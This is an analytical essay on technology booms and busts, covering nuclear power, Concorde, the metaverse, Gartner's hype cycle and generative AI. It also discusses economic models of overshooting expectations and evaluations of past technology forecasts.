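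Utilities ordered an average of 23 nuclear reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. They placed their last order of the boom in 1978, and by 1994 they had completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1973.

Reactor costs had risen, although planners had expected them to fall. Adjusted for inflation, reactors begun in 1976–77 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt as those begun in 1966–67. Utilities raised their estimates as they gained experience, but in each group of plants the final cost was still between two and four times the first estimate. Gielecki and Hewlett give several reasons. Builders moved to large reactors before learning much from small ones, most plants were custom designs, and construction took so long that lessons from one plant came too late for the next. New safety rules also forced changes to plants already under construction.

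Growth in US electricity demand slowed at the same time, from 8.3% a year between 1950 and 1973, fast enough to double demand in about nine years, to 2.9% a year over the next two decades. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that by September 1974 utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine.

Nuclear power's decline began years before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though popular accounts often blame the accident. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the accident and another 61 in the years after. The accident turned public opinion against new plants and led to stricter rules, which made a recovery harder.

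Nuclear power remained a significant source of electricity after its ordering boom. In 1993, twenty years after the boom, 109 reactors generated 21% of US electricity, but nuclear plants made up 47% of the value of the country's generating assets, which made them a poor bargain. Worldwide, reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), but their share of the total had fallen to 9%, from around 17% in the mid-1990s. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, dates the fall below 10% to 2022.

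Nuclear technology remained dangerous after nuclear power disappointed commercially. Reactors and nuclear weapons rely on the same physics, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986, eight years after the last reactor order of the American boom. Someone who concluded in 1978 that the promises of atomic energy were hype would have been largely right about electricity but would have learned nothing about the risk of nuclear war.

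### Supersonic passenger flight

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the United States announced a larger rival the next year. Many people in aviation expected supersonic jets to take over long-distance travel. By the late 1960s airlines held options to buy more than 70 Concordes.

Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time, as its engineers had promised. But an aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom on the ground along its whole path. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the US regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land, which left mainly ocean routes. Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as the Boeing 747, which had entered service in 1970, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled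 in 1973–74.

Pan Am and TWA, two of the largest American airlines, gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and most others followed. By the time service began in 1976, development had cost the British and French governments more than £1 billion, several times the original estimate. Only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers, all for the two countries' national airlines, which sold fast crossings to a small number of wealthy travellers. As with Three Mile Island, new orders had stopped long before the accident, a crash near Paris in 2000 that killed 113 people. Concorde retired in 2003.

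Regulation mattered here, but removing it might not have been enough. Fuel and maintenance would still have made tickets expensive, and there would have been few aircraft sales to cover the development costs. A US executive order of June 2025 told the regulator to lift the ban, which may provide a new test.

### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and said its future lay in the metaverse, shared virtual worlds where people would use headsets to work, shop and meet. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. Other companies rushed to buy virtual land and open virtual shops.

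Internal documents leaked in October 2022 showed that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against an original target of 500,000 by the end of the year. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because of a weak advertising market. Investment kept rising after expectations had collapsed, as it had with the railways. The division that builds headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds lost nearly $48 billion from 2022 to 2024. In early 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff and shifted money towards glasses.

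Most people wanted to do little in a virtual office or shop that they could not do more easily on a phone or laptop, even though headsets had become better and cheaper and no regulator had blocked them. It is too early to call this ending permanent, and the answer also depends on what counts as a metaverse. Roblox, an online platform of games and virtual spaces, had over 100 million daily users in 2025, most of them without headsets.

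### Comparing the endings

| Case | Peak | Fall | Use about twenty years later | What decided the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | £43.9 million invested in 1847 | Shares hit their low in late 1849 | Roughly 15,000 miles of line by 1870, up from 2,441 in 1845 | Demand was real but grew more slowly than investment |
| Internet and telecoms | Nasdaq peak in March 2000 | Index down 78% by October 2002 | More than nine in ten American adults online | Broadband and smartphones arrived after the crash |
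| Factory electrification | No single peak | No comparable crash | Under 5% of factory drive in 1900, but 78% by 1929 | Cheap power and redesigned factories |
| US nuclear power | About 23 reactors ordered a year, 1965–73 | No orders for decades after 1978 | 21% of US electricity in 1993 | Rising costs and slower growth in demand, then stricter rules |
| Supersonic flight | Options on more than 70 Concordes | Most options dropped from 1973 | Two airlines | Noise, the overland ban and fuel costs |
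| Metaverse | Meta's change of name in 2021 | Meta's shares down almost two-thirds in 2022 | Not yet known | Little demand so far |

Falling share prices were a poor guide to whether a technology would spread. Railway and internet shares both crashed, but both technologies spread. Trends in use and cost were more informative. Railway revenue rose every year from 1845 to 1852, including the years when shareholders were losing most, and people kept going online after 2000. In contrast, the cost of new nuclear plants was climbing well before orders stopped, and Concorde had lost most of its customers before its first commercial flight. A crash in AI shares alone should therefore do little to raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of stagnation. A lasting rise in the cost of getting useful work from AI, or customers trying it and leaving, would be much stronger evidence.

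We can't tell from six cases how often each ending happens. Three of the six technologies spread widely, but the base rate isn't necessarily 50%, because people remember technologies that changed the world or failed spectacularly. A fair count would also have to include those that seldom appear in lists of technology booms, such as the sail-powered trains and rocket-powered locomotives that Harford says promoters backed in the 1830s.

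The causes are also easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Costs, demand and regulation all became less favorable to American nuclear power within about a decade, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing countries helps a little. France built many reactors to a few standard designs and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, so physics did not limit nuclear power to a small share. But France also had a state-owned utility and little coal or oil, which makes it hard to say how much the standard designs contributed.

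Two booms in the same technology and the same country can end in opposite ways. Britain's railway mania of the 1830s was about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Share prices fell after both, but within a few years the lines begun during the 1830s boom were doing well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents the earlier mania as a huge and wildly speculative boom that made money for its investors. Investors in the 1840s had seen sceptics proved wrong only a few years before, and many concluded that the sceptics were wrong again.

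## How often technologies follow the hype cycle

To find out how often a slump is permanent, researchers need a count across many technologies. Their main source is the hype-cycle charts that Gartner has published since 1995. Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who devised the chart, kept seeing the same sequence. She said that people got excited, then found that "these things are harder than we thought they'd be". A backlash followed "until somebody gets it right, often Apple", and then everyone adopted the technology (quoted in Marketoonist, *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022).

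### The curve

The company's fullest early account is by Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. It divides the curve into five phases:

- Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually before there is a product to buy.
- Peak of inflated expectations: start-ups multiply, and many large firms look at the technology without acting. Faults in the first products then bring bad press.
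- Trough of disillusionment: some early trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and sellers merge or close. The survivors improve their products.
- Slope of enlightenment: better products appear and firms learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this phase, often well under 5% of potential customers use it.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30% of the intended customers.

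The horizontal axis shows maturity. Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" until about 2009 and now labels it "expectations". The two differ, since a technology in the middle of a scandal is highly visible although people expect little of it. Neither version has units, and each technology has its own scale, so the heights of two technologies cannot be compared. Linden and Fenn attribute the line's first rise to media excitement and its second to better performance and growing use.

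Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. Early in the cycle they go mainly by the amount of hype, and later by what they know about performance and adoption. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they look at share prices, media mentions and client enquiries, but they use their judgement, not a formula, to decide the final position.

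Technologies move through the cycle at very different speeds. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for the fastest technologies, five to eight for normal ones and one or two decades for the slowest, while Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years. It is therefore impossible to tell from the curve whether a technology that has spent a decade in the trough has failed or is just slow.

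Linden and Fenn claimed that "most technologies will inevitably progress through the pattern of overenthusiasm and disillusionment", because human attitudes stay the same whatever the technology. They also described technologies that don't recover, including "ghosts", which work but which too few people want, and "extinct" ones, which lose to a competitor. They listed AI as a "phoenix", a technology that repeatedly passes through enthusiasm and disillusionment, and said expert systems had shrunk to a niche. They counted video on demand as a ghost, but it was only early, and streaming services later made it an ordinary way to watch television.

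### Three tests

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany compared Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies, mainly those since 2000. He could find no earlier review of the charts as a series. Icon Ventures, the firm where he worked, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly as predicted. Over 50 appeared for a single year. Several of the most important technologies of the period were missing until they were already mainstream, and others made progress when hardly anyone was paying attention. The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but it took decades longer to mature.

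In an academic study, *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert reached a similar conclusion. They searched Gartner's own technology databases for the expected peak, disappointment and recovery, and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers still look for peaks and recoveries, but within older models of how technologies develop and without assuming that every technology goes through the same sequence.

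The figures now quoted most often come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work by following technologies through Gartner's data and adding its own analysis. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough did not recover. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general bust, while Web3 (a proposed internet built on cryptocurrency technology) and carbon nanotubes slumped and had not recovered.

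### What the two figures imply together

Suppose both of The Economist's figures apply to the same 100 technologies. Twenty complete the path, and six in ten of those that enter the trough stay there. The 20 must be the four in ten that get out, so 50 enter the trough (20 ÷ 0.4) and 30 do not recover. The other 50 never have this kind of slump, either because they spread steadily or because nobody was ever excited about them.

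On these numbers, 40% of technologies that go through a slump later succeed. Enthusiasts who treat disappointment as a normal stage on the way to success are therefore wrong more often than not, but a slump alone is not enough for sceptics to conclude that a technology is finished.

The Economist's wording leaves it unclear whether the two figures cover the same set of technologies. The fifth refers to "breakthrough technologies", and the six in ten to all forms of technology that fell into the trough. If breakthroughs were a select group, they may have recovered more often than the rest. If 80% of the breakthroughs that entered the trough recovered, only 25 in 100 breakthroughs would have entered it, but if 25% recovered, 80 would have. The share entering could be anything from 20% to 100%, so the split into 50, 20 and 30 would no longer follow. The estimate that six in ten do not return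 would be unaffected, because it concerns only technologies already in the trough.

A technology can also climb out of the trough without ever becoming widespread. If that happened to a quarter of those that climbed out, 67 technologies in 100 would have entered the trough. Of those 67, 40 would have stayed there, 7 would have climbed out without becoming widespread, and 20 would have become widespread.

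### Why the counts are shaky

Any tally made on a particular date counts technologies that will recover later as failures. In a hypothetical example, 100 technologies have entered the trough and 40 have recovered, but 30 of the other 60 entered only in the past few years. The recovery rate is 40% across all 100 but 57% among the 70 that have had time to recover, so the same records could support the claim that most technologies recover.

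Technologies can also disappear from the charts because they failed or because they succeeded. An analyst in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some technologies never leave the trough, and says Gartner regularly checks whether a technology has gone away, become obsolete or been folded into something else. Being folded into something else can be a success, as with "push" technology, which sends users information they haven't requested. It stopped being a separate category because it became part of other products. Counting every missing technology as a failure will therefore overstate how often technologies fail, while leaving them all out will probably understate it.

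Linden and Fenn say that text messaging and instant messaging spread with so little publicity that they skipped both the peak and the trough of the hype cycle. If Gartner's charts omit many such technologies, a count based on the charts will overstate how often successful technologies go through a slump.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one technology. Mullany named cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had followed the curve. The Economist said that cloud computing never had a bust, and that the idea of a 3D printer in every home never recovered from one. Both can be right about 3D printing, because factories use it and few households do. Linden and Fenn themselves placed speech recognition on the slope for call centres but in the trough for desktop computers.

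AI is especially easy to divide into separate technologies. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that cloud AI services were on the slope of enlightenment in 2023 but back in the trough a year later. Gartner attributed the reversal to new services based on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which had brought new problems with capacity, reliability and cost. The entry had kept its name even though the product had changed. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* instead gives separate entries to several kinds of software for building and managing AI agents. Counting AI as one technology gives a single unfinished case, while counting its parts gives expert systems as a failure and computer vision, which Gartner considers mature, as a success.

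Even a perfect count would measure attention and adoption, not what technologies can do. A technology can improve while the press ignores it, as neural networks did before the present boom. When The Economist asked Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, whether the cycle could be tested, he said "vibe-based data" made it hard to say anything definitive. The six-in-ten figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often enthusiasm and use fail to return, and forecasters who use it as a base rate for AI should allow a wide margin of error.

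### The curve as a guide to buyers

Gartner sells the curve mainly as advice on when to adopt a technology. It is meant to stop firms from buying too early out of excitement or giving up too soon out of disappointment. Linden and Fenn advise even adventurous firms to adopt a technology before the trough only if it matters to their strategy, and they recommend other tools for choosing between technologies.

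This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that many technologies do not follow the curve. A warning about fashion can help a firm even if some slumps never end. But whether the firm should follow the advice not to give up still depends on how often technologies recover and what it costs to wait. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and would bring in $5 million if the technology recovers. With a 40% chance of recovery, the trial would return $2 million on average. A $3 million commitment with the same chance and payoff would lose $1 million on average. The curve does not show how likely recovery is, so a buyer needs other evidence about the particular technology.

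### Generative AI in the trough

Gartner put generative AI at the top of the peak in 2023. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) described it as "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", and BigDATAwire (2024) noted that it was about to enter the trough on the accompanying chart. A separate chart for finance departments, which Gartner (2024) published the same month, still had generative AI at the peak. By August 2025 it was in the trough on the main AI chart. BigDATAwire (2025) linked the decline to customers' difficulties, such as messy data and missing skills. Only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI.

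In January 2026 John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, said that AI would be in the trough "throughout 2026". He told CIO Dive that expectations of AI "won't get lower than they are this year". But in the same announcement, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise by 44% during the year, to $2.52 trillion. In May Gartner (2026) raised the forecast to 47% and $2.59 trillion. Capability also rose, with METR's 12-hour estimate for software tasks coming in February 2026, at least half a year after Gartner put generative AI in the trough.

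The spending figures do not prove that Gartner misplaced the technology. Just over half of the increase it forecast in January was for infrastructure, and technology companies were paying for most of that in the hope of later sales. Their intended customers were more cautious, and the trough describes those customers' mood. Software spending is a better guide to what customers were buying, and Gartner expected it to grow by nearly 60% in 2026, to $452 billion. If that forecast is about right, AI companies' sales grew quickly in a year when their customers' expectations were supposedly at their lowest. The technology's place in the trough was therefore poor evidence that its capabilities or sales were stagnating.

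Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, calls large language models the most mature technology on its chart and predicts that assistants such as ChatGPT will soon reach the plateau. It also predicts that through 2028 at least half of generative AI projects will exceed their budgets. In October Gartner (2026) reported that customers' worries had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and worth the money. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, though more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner predicted that over 40% of agent projects would be cancelled by the end of 2027.

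If assistants reach the plateau soon, they will have gone from peak to plateau in about four years. Linden and Fenn would have called that unusually fast for any technology, and in 2003 they put AI among the slowest technologies.

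## Why expectations overshoot

Exaggeration is the obvious explanation for a boom that ends in disappointment, and sociologists have described how competition for funding encourages it. Economists and mathematical modellers have found other possible causes of a bust, or of a long wait for results, that would apply even if nobody exaggerated. These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence can partly distinguish between them.

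### Promises that become obligations

A new technology usually performs badly at first, so its developers have to win support by promising what it will do later. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that people then turn these promises into requirements. This idea became central to the sociology of expectations, a field that Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced in a journal editorial of that name.

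The process begins with a broad promise that interests funders, firms and regulators, who turn it into specific targets and provide money on the understanding that developers will meet them. Developers who succeed gain credibility and can raise more. If they fall short, supporters may tolerate this for a while, but eventually they lower their expectations or leave. Supporters take on obligations too, since a government that has announced a research programme has a reputation to protect. Nerlich (2017) quotes an early article in the field that describes expectations as "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

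Competition can push promises too high. Suppose two laboratories each expect to need ten years to develop a product. If one wins a grant by promising it in five, the other has a reason to promise it in four next time, and soon both have committed to dates that neither believes. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found such a "rhetorical expectations race" in hydrogen fuel cells, alongside a real race to innovate. After ten years of hype, private research money became hard to get. In *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, they report that people in the field felt they were suffering the consequences of their earlier overpromising.

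This explanation assumes that funders don't fully correct for exaggeration. If they knew that every developer's estimate was half the true waiting time, they could double it and avoid disappointment. So some funders must either be unable to judge the claims or gain from the boom anyway, as early investors do when they sell to later ones at a higher price.

The evidence comes mainly from case studies. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) concluded that early hopes for biotechnology were rarely in proportion to the results. *Biomass boom or bubble* traces two rounds of hype and disappointment in biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into fuel gas. But in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) found that the patterns varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, as did each field's ability to cope with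 disappointment. Such studies can show how promises create obligations, but they can't show how often promises cause a bust, because researchers tend to choose technologies known for hype.

The undated promises that Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype" can delay disappointment. People also disagree about what "human-level AI" means, what such a system would be for and how much it would be worth. Vagueness also lets promoters move on to another use after a setback, which they can't do with a narrowly defined product such as insulin. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of very rapid growth, add to the effect by backing firms with no immediate prospect of profit.

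Belsunces Gonçalves bases this argument on statements by people leading the effort to build human-level AI. These statements illustrate the argument but do not test it. The argument also leaves out creditors. A company can avoid saying when human-level AI will arrive, but it still has to pay interest on the money it borrows for data centres. Its revenue could therefore disappoint investors long before anyone knows whether the promise of human-level AI was false.

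### Rational learning

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the finance economists Pástor and Veronesi asked whether share prices could rise and fall like a bubble if every investor were rational. Their model has a small "new economy" that uses a new technology and a large "old economy" that does not. Nobody knows how productive the technology is, but investors learn by watching firms in the new economy. The old economy adopts the technology only if the expected gain outweighs the risk and the cost of converting, and it cannot reverse that decision.

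Good news about a new technology pushes share prices up by raising expected profits, but it also pushes them down by making widespread adoption more likely. While only a few firms use the technology, investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, a bad result would hurt nearly everything they own, so they will pay less for shares that would fall along with the rest.

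A simplified example with two outcomes shows how the second effect can win. Suppose a share will pay $150 if the technology turns out well and $50 if it turns out badly. Let q be the chance that it turns out well, and let m be the value to investors of an extra dollar in the bad outcome, compared with one in the good outcome. Then:

price = [q × 150 + (1 − q) × m × 50] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × m]

In this example, m is 1 while the technology is confined to a few firms. After widespread adoption, a bad outcome would make everyone poorer, so an extra dollar would matter more and m rises to 3.

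| Stage | q | m | Expected payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms use the technology | 50% | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| Good news, but adoption still looks unlikely | 70% | 1 | $120 | $120 |
| More good news, and the whole economy adopts | 75% | 3 | $125 | $100 |

The price falls by a sixth at the last stage even though the outlook has improved. Investors who buy at $100 expect to receive $125 on average, and the extra $25 is their reward for taking a risk they cannot spread. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the first two rows ignore the small chance of adoption.)

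Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect prices to fall. The rise and fall appears only in hindsight, because historians study the technologies that succeeded. With the model's main settings, a new technology starts with about a 2% chance of widespread adoption. In the rare successes, the news was unusually good, so prices first rose with expected profits and later fell as the risk became more widespread. Across all 50,000 simulated histories, including the failures, investors on average earned what they had expected.

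Uncertainty can also justify high prices at the start of a boom, because growth compounds. Suppose a firm is equally likely to grow at 20% a year for ten years or not to grow at all. Its expected size after ten years is 3.6 times its original size, the average of 6.2 and 1. A firm certain to grow at 10% a year would reach only 2.6 times its original size, although the average growth rate is the same.

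Pástor and Veronesi found several of the patterns they expected in the dot-com boom. The beta of the Nasdaq index doubled from 1 to 2 between 1997 and mid-2002, meaning that the index now tended to move by 2% when the rest of the market moved by 1%. Technology shares had become more exposed to market-wide risks. US productivity growth then rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Pástor and Veronesi concluded that the economy had widely adopted the internet by 2002. They also found that American railway shares fell further than other shares before and during 1857, when railways were expanding west of the Mississippi.

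Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that, with the main settings, prices fall only if the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Near that date, a little good news can change adoption from "never" to "now", so the risk jumps. The example above also assumes a fixed date. If firms can adopt whenever it suits them, each piece of good news brings adoption slightly closer, risk rises gradually, and prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had examined this more realistic version but reported only the ratio of share prices to the book value of firms' assets, which can fall while prices rise.

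Gutierrez and Ready also looked for prices falling while expected profits were still rising, a pattern that would distinguish this explanation from others. In the dot-com crash, profitability fell sharply along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, the prices and profitability of AI firms rose together. Gutierrez and Ready argue that AI adoption had already gone far enough that prices would be falling if the mechanism were strong, though they admit that nobody can measure the chance of economy-wide adoption precisely. This is a strong case against using the model to explain a crash in AI shares.

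According to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), the simplest lesson of the research is that the ratio of AI firms' share prices to their earnings will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The ratio can fall without a crash. If a share rises from $100 to $150 while annual earnings per share rise from $2 to $5, the ratio falls from 50 to 30 and the shareholder still makes money.

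### Investment in a network of technologies

Booms can also end because supply responds late to demand. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, model a network in which growth in one technology enlarges the market for related ones. For each technology, they track supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and market capacity (u), which is the most demand the market can hold. A prime mark means the rate of change:

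- Supply: x′ = bz − dx. Investment adds to supply, which otherwise runs down.
- Demand: y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy. Demand grows towards the market's capacity, and supply satisfies some of it.
- Investment: z′ = αxy − cz. Investment grows when supply meets demand, and otherwise runs down.
- Market capacity: u′ = σ × max(0, Σyₖ − y). Here Σyₖ is the demand for related technologies. Strong demand for them enlarges the market, which never shrinks.

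The letters b, c, d and r are fixed rates. The two most important parameters are α, which sets how strongly sales attract investment, and σ, which sets how strongly technologies enlarge each other's markets. Roman and Bertolotti call σ the diffusion rate, but it doesn't describe how a technology spreads among users.

With a single technology and a fixed market capacity of 100, the result depends on α:

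- Below 0.001, investment is too weak to sustain any supply.
- Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down. At 0.002, for example, demand settles at 50, half the market's capacity.
- Above about 0.005, booms and busts repeat indefinitely. Strong sales attract investment, but the supply it pays for arrives later and keeps growing after it has used up much of the demand. Investment then collapses, supply runs down, demand recovers, and the cycle begins again.

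Connecting the technologies makes the market less stable. Roman and Bertolotti's main network has ten technologies, each linked to five others. With α at 0.001, the network settles down when σ is also 0.001 but goes through irregular booms and busts when σ is 0.005. These cycles are chaotic, so two runs with almost identical starting points soon look very different. The booms and busts generally get larger until demand falls to zero. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable at lower values of α or σ.

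Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameter values to illustrate these patterns rather than fitting them to data. They also gave every technology the same rates, invented the network, and assumed that demand recovers after customers have bought what they want. Their main comparison with a real boom uses 6.1 million sales of NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) from 2017 to 2021, and they judged the resemblance by eye. So nobody can tell whether investment in AI today is above or below the model's threshold, or how many years one of its cycles would last.

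The model also leaves out what people believe and how well the technology works. It shows that overinvestment can happen without false beliefs, but not that it did in any particular boom. Roman and Bertolotti say that the AI winter of the 1980s had intellectual as well as economic causes, and they call another winter plausible but not inevitable. They advise slowing investment and helping knowledge spread between technologies. Helping knowledge spread fits poorly with their finding that a high σ causes instability, unless the new links also make the network less dependent on a few hubs, as they hope open standards would.

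### The productivity J-curve

A technology can also disappoint because its costs come first and its benefits later. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries, have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics miss much of this investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms invest and too high when the investment pays off. On a graph, this looks like a J, with a dip and then a longer rise.

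Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. In the first year of a new system, ten of them redesign the work, so output falls to 90. Measured output per worker falls 10%, although the firm has also produced a better way of working. For the next six years, all 100 workers use it and produce 102 units a year. Measured productivity is then 2% above its original level, because the measure leaves out the firm's investment in the redesign. The firm gave up 10 units and gained 12, a modest return for the wait, but its workers never got more from the same resources.

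For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error. When there is one type of investment, it amounts to:

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here h is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment, and s is measured investment as a share of output. Suppose h is 2 and s is 2%. If investment grows by 30% and the capital stock by 10%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 15%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.4 points. The error disappears when investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

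Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated hidden investment by comparing firms' stock-market values with the assets on their books and treating part of the difference as unrecorded capital. With this adjustment for software and computer hardware, their estimate of US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The method depends on share prices being about right, so during a bubble it would count investors' overoptimism as useful hidden capital.

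For AI, they calculated how much hidden investment would explain the slowdown in US economic growth, from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. For 2017 it was $107 billion, or 2.7 to 4.1 times companies' measured investment in AI. They thought this ratio plausible because earlier research had found even larger ones for computers. But companies had spent far less on AI only a few years before, so AI could not explain most of the earlier slowdown.

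Data on individual factories suggest that the dip is partly a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use. A method meant to isolate AI's effect gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had AI expertise. Unfinished goods piled up and plants cut jobs. At older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

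Early adopters that survived grew faster on average in later years. Among younger plants, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains began to exceed the losses. Because the later comparison includes only survivors, it probably overstates the benefits of adoption across all the firms that tried it. It also covers a period before ChatGPT, when AI in factories mostly meant predictive systems.

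### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Promises and obligations | Funding falls after developers miss deadlines, most of all where they promised most |
| Rational learning | Share prices fall while profit forecasts are still rising |
| Investment in a network | Suppliers have built more than customers want, even though their forecasts were sound when they placed their orders |
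| Productivity J-curve | Firms that adopt the technology fall behind similar firms and later overtake them |

These explanations can overlap. Before the telecoms crash of 2001–2002, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they needed, which fits the network model, but many had also relied on a false claim about the growth of internet traffic. The builders' own forecasts are the best evidence of which explanation matters more in such a case. The delay between investment and supply is the more likely cause if they built too much despite good estimates of demand, while the promises are more to blame if their estimates were inflated.

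The J-curve is the hardest explanation to test early, because technologies that fail also begin with losses. Researchers would have to follow the same firms for years, including those that abandoned the technology or closed. They cannot tell from national productivity figures whether the firms with the largest early losses are the ones that later gain.

Even a correct explanation of a bust would not be enough to predict whether the technology will recover. That depends on how useful and cheap the technology turns out to be, which these theories either assume or leave out. Pástor and Veronesi's model draws the technology's productivity at random, while the sociologists study what people promise, not how well the technology will eventually work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that hidden investments earn back their cost on average. Demand eventually falls to zero in Roman and Bertolotti's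 unstable networks, but only with parameter values they chose for illustration.

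## Past forecasts scored against what happened

Theories of overshooting explain why forecasts of a technology might be too high, but they don't show how often this happens. Researchers can find out by grading recorded forecasts against events. Good collections of forecasts from before 2016 are rare. Since then, surveys and forecasting tournaments have asked thousands of people questions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the answers with results.

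### Long-range technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a "truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

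About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. The economist John Kay adds that anyone who had projected the progress of the mid-1960s forward would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Optimistic forecasts therefore have a poor record for technology in general but a good one for computing, so how much that record supports optimism about AI depends on whether a forecaster treats AI as a branch of computing.

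Kahn and Wiener were much too confident overall. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which leaves some doubt about the probability they gave each innovation. But they also published a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave everything on the main list a probability above 83%.

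*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Muehlhauser looked for more records like these but could learn little from most of them, for reasons he gives in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). The wording is often too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. A precise forecast may be impossible to check because no agency still publishes the figure. Forecasters seldom stated their confidence, which matters because getting half right is respectable at 50% confidence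 but terrible at 90%. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of ordinary people at the time, to show which forecasts were easy. Forecasters had little reason to be accurate if nobody planned to check. Few organisers designed their studies to show which methods worked, and the questions and methods often differ from those that interest forecasters today.

Forecasters can also get a perfect record by making easy predictions. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100% for mostly very conservative predictions. Luu found most of the forecasts by Alvin Toffler, a best-selling futurist, too vague to grade.

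### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

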